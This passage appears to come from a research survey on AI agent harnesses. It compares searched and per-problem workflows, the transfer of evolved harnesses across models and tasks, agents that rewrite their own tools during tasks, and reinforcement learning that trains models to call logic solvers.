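The score to beat comes from the best hand-designed rival in the rows for Hu, Lee and Zhang, and from the starting harness in the other rows. AFlow would have scored 94.7 in the fourth row if its search had used GPT-4o-mini itself, so the best order depends somewhat on the model.

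Other tests were less encouraging. *AutoSaddler* also moved a harness that Meta-Harness had found, and the harness scored 30.2 against the default's 30.0. *VERSE* (2026) gave ten evolved harnesses to new models and found an average gain close to zero. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as bad quoting in shell commands, carried over, but fixes for one model's habits did not. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness evolved on three tasks helped with other tasks in the same family and with a new model, but not clearly with unrelated families.

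Single-attempt scores may also make these transfers look better than they are. When Kim and colleagues moved a text-classification harness to three new datasets, pass@1 rose slightly on two of them, but pass@64 was lower than the original harness's on all three.

### One order for every problem, or a new one each time

A searched order and one written for each problem are easy to confuse, because a model writes the code in both cases. In the earlier notation, with *x* for the problem, they look like this:

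```
searched, then frozen:    F* = the F with the best average score on sample problems
                          next = F*(t, ok)
generated per problem:    F_x = G(x)
                          next = F_x(t, ok)
```

AFlow and ADAS are of the first kind. Once the search ends, *F** is as fixed as a handwritten workflow and does not change with the problem. In the second kind, a generator *G* reads each problem at run time and writes a workflow for it. If *G* finishes before any component has run, the workflow can adapt only to the wording of the problem. *RobustFlow* (2025) lists FlowReasoner among the systems that work this way. *HierFlow* (2026) goes further and uses extra computation at run time to search for a workflow.

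Wang, Xu and colleagues compared AFlow's best single workflow with ScoreFlow, which trains a generator to write a new workflow for each problem. ScoreFlow scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher on three benchmarks and 0.3 lower on the fourth. They argue that this doesn't justify generating a workflow for every problem, since AFlow's five best workflows together covered at least as many problems as ScoreFlow on most of the benchmarks. But that comparison counts a problem as covered if any of the five answers is right, while ScoreFlow had only one answer. The small gap when each method had one attempt supports their view better.

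Each benchmark also contains one kind of problem, which suits a single workflow. A mixture of deduction and ordering puzzles, like the one on which choosing a language for each problem gained 16 points, would be a harder test for a frozen order. Freezing the order is still cheaper when the problems are alike. *MetaAgent* (2025) found that designing a system for each case cost more than designing one for each type of task.

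The largest gains came from changing the harness while the agent was working. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar visual games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a person needs. With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1. When the agents could rewrite their notes, tools and instructions at any point, the scores rose to 77.5 and 38.2. With notes alone, Claude scored 59.3. The agents wrote tools such as one that compares successive frames of a game.

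On five simulation games, the same idea gained only about four to six points. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think it works where tasks are unfamiliar and the environment gives detailed feedback. They did not test symbolic solvers, but proof checkers also give detailed feedback, so the idea may work well for formal proof too.

### Training the model to choose

All these searches leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to train it to make the choices well. Sang and colleagues argue that control is moving from hand-written code into the model's parameters. They reason that teaching a model by imitation requires complete records of good work, which are very expensive to produce for long tasks. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the outcome, and the model can discover methods that no person recorded. InternGeometry learned to choose its moves by reinforcement learning.

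Solvers suit this kind of training because they can score the model's output. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains a model to call any of five solvers while reasoning in words. For each training problem, the system picks one solver at random and requires the model to use it. The model earns a reward of 0.1 if its final call runs and uses the required solver. The system also extracts the model's formula and uses Z3 to check whether it is logically equivalent to the correct one. If the correct formula is (*x* or not *y*) and the model writes (*x* or *y*), the check fails because only the model's formula is true when *x* is false and *y* is true.

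Logic-LM's repair loop had no check of meaning like this one, which works only in training, where the correct formula is known. The random draw stops the model from relying on a single solver, but it also means that this part of the reward teaches the model how to use five solvers but not which one to pick.

The main objection to trained control is that the controller is tied to the tools and tasks it was trained on. In a hand-written pipeline, one can replace Prover9 with a better prover by changing one module and its prompt. A trained controller may keep writing for the solver it was trained with. *MATCH* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate records of tool use perform poorly with unseen tools and unfamiliar kinds of argument. Reinforcement learning is meant to help. Of the many reward schemes researchers have tried, some give credit only for a fully correct call, others give partial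 credit for the right tool or argument names, and one penalises unnecessary calls. All of them still depend on which tools and tasks the trainers included.

The objection is weaker for large general models, which learn from many tools and can read a description of a new one. For example, Claude Code did well with the Lean tools that Liu, Zhou and colleagues added to it. But the model had probably seen plenty of Lean code, because it is public, so this result is weak evidence of how well a model would use a solver with an unfamiliar notation. *AIProver* combines both approaches by alternating between evolving the harness and training the model inside it. If *VERSE* is right that fixes for one model's habits don't carry over to other models, fitting the harness and model this closely will make either one harder to replace.
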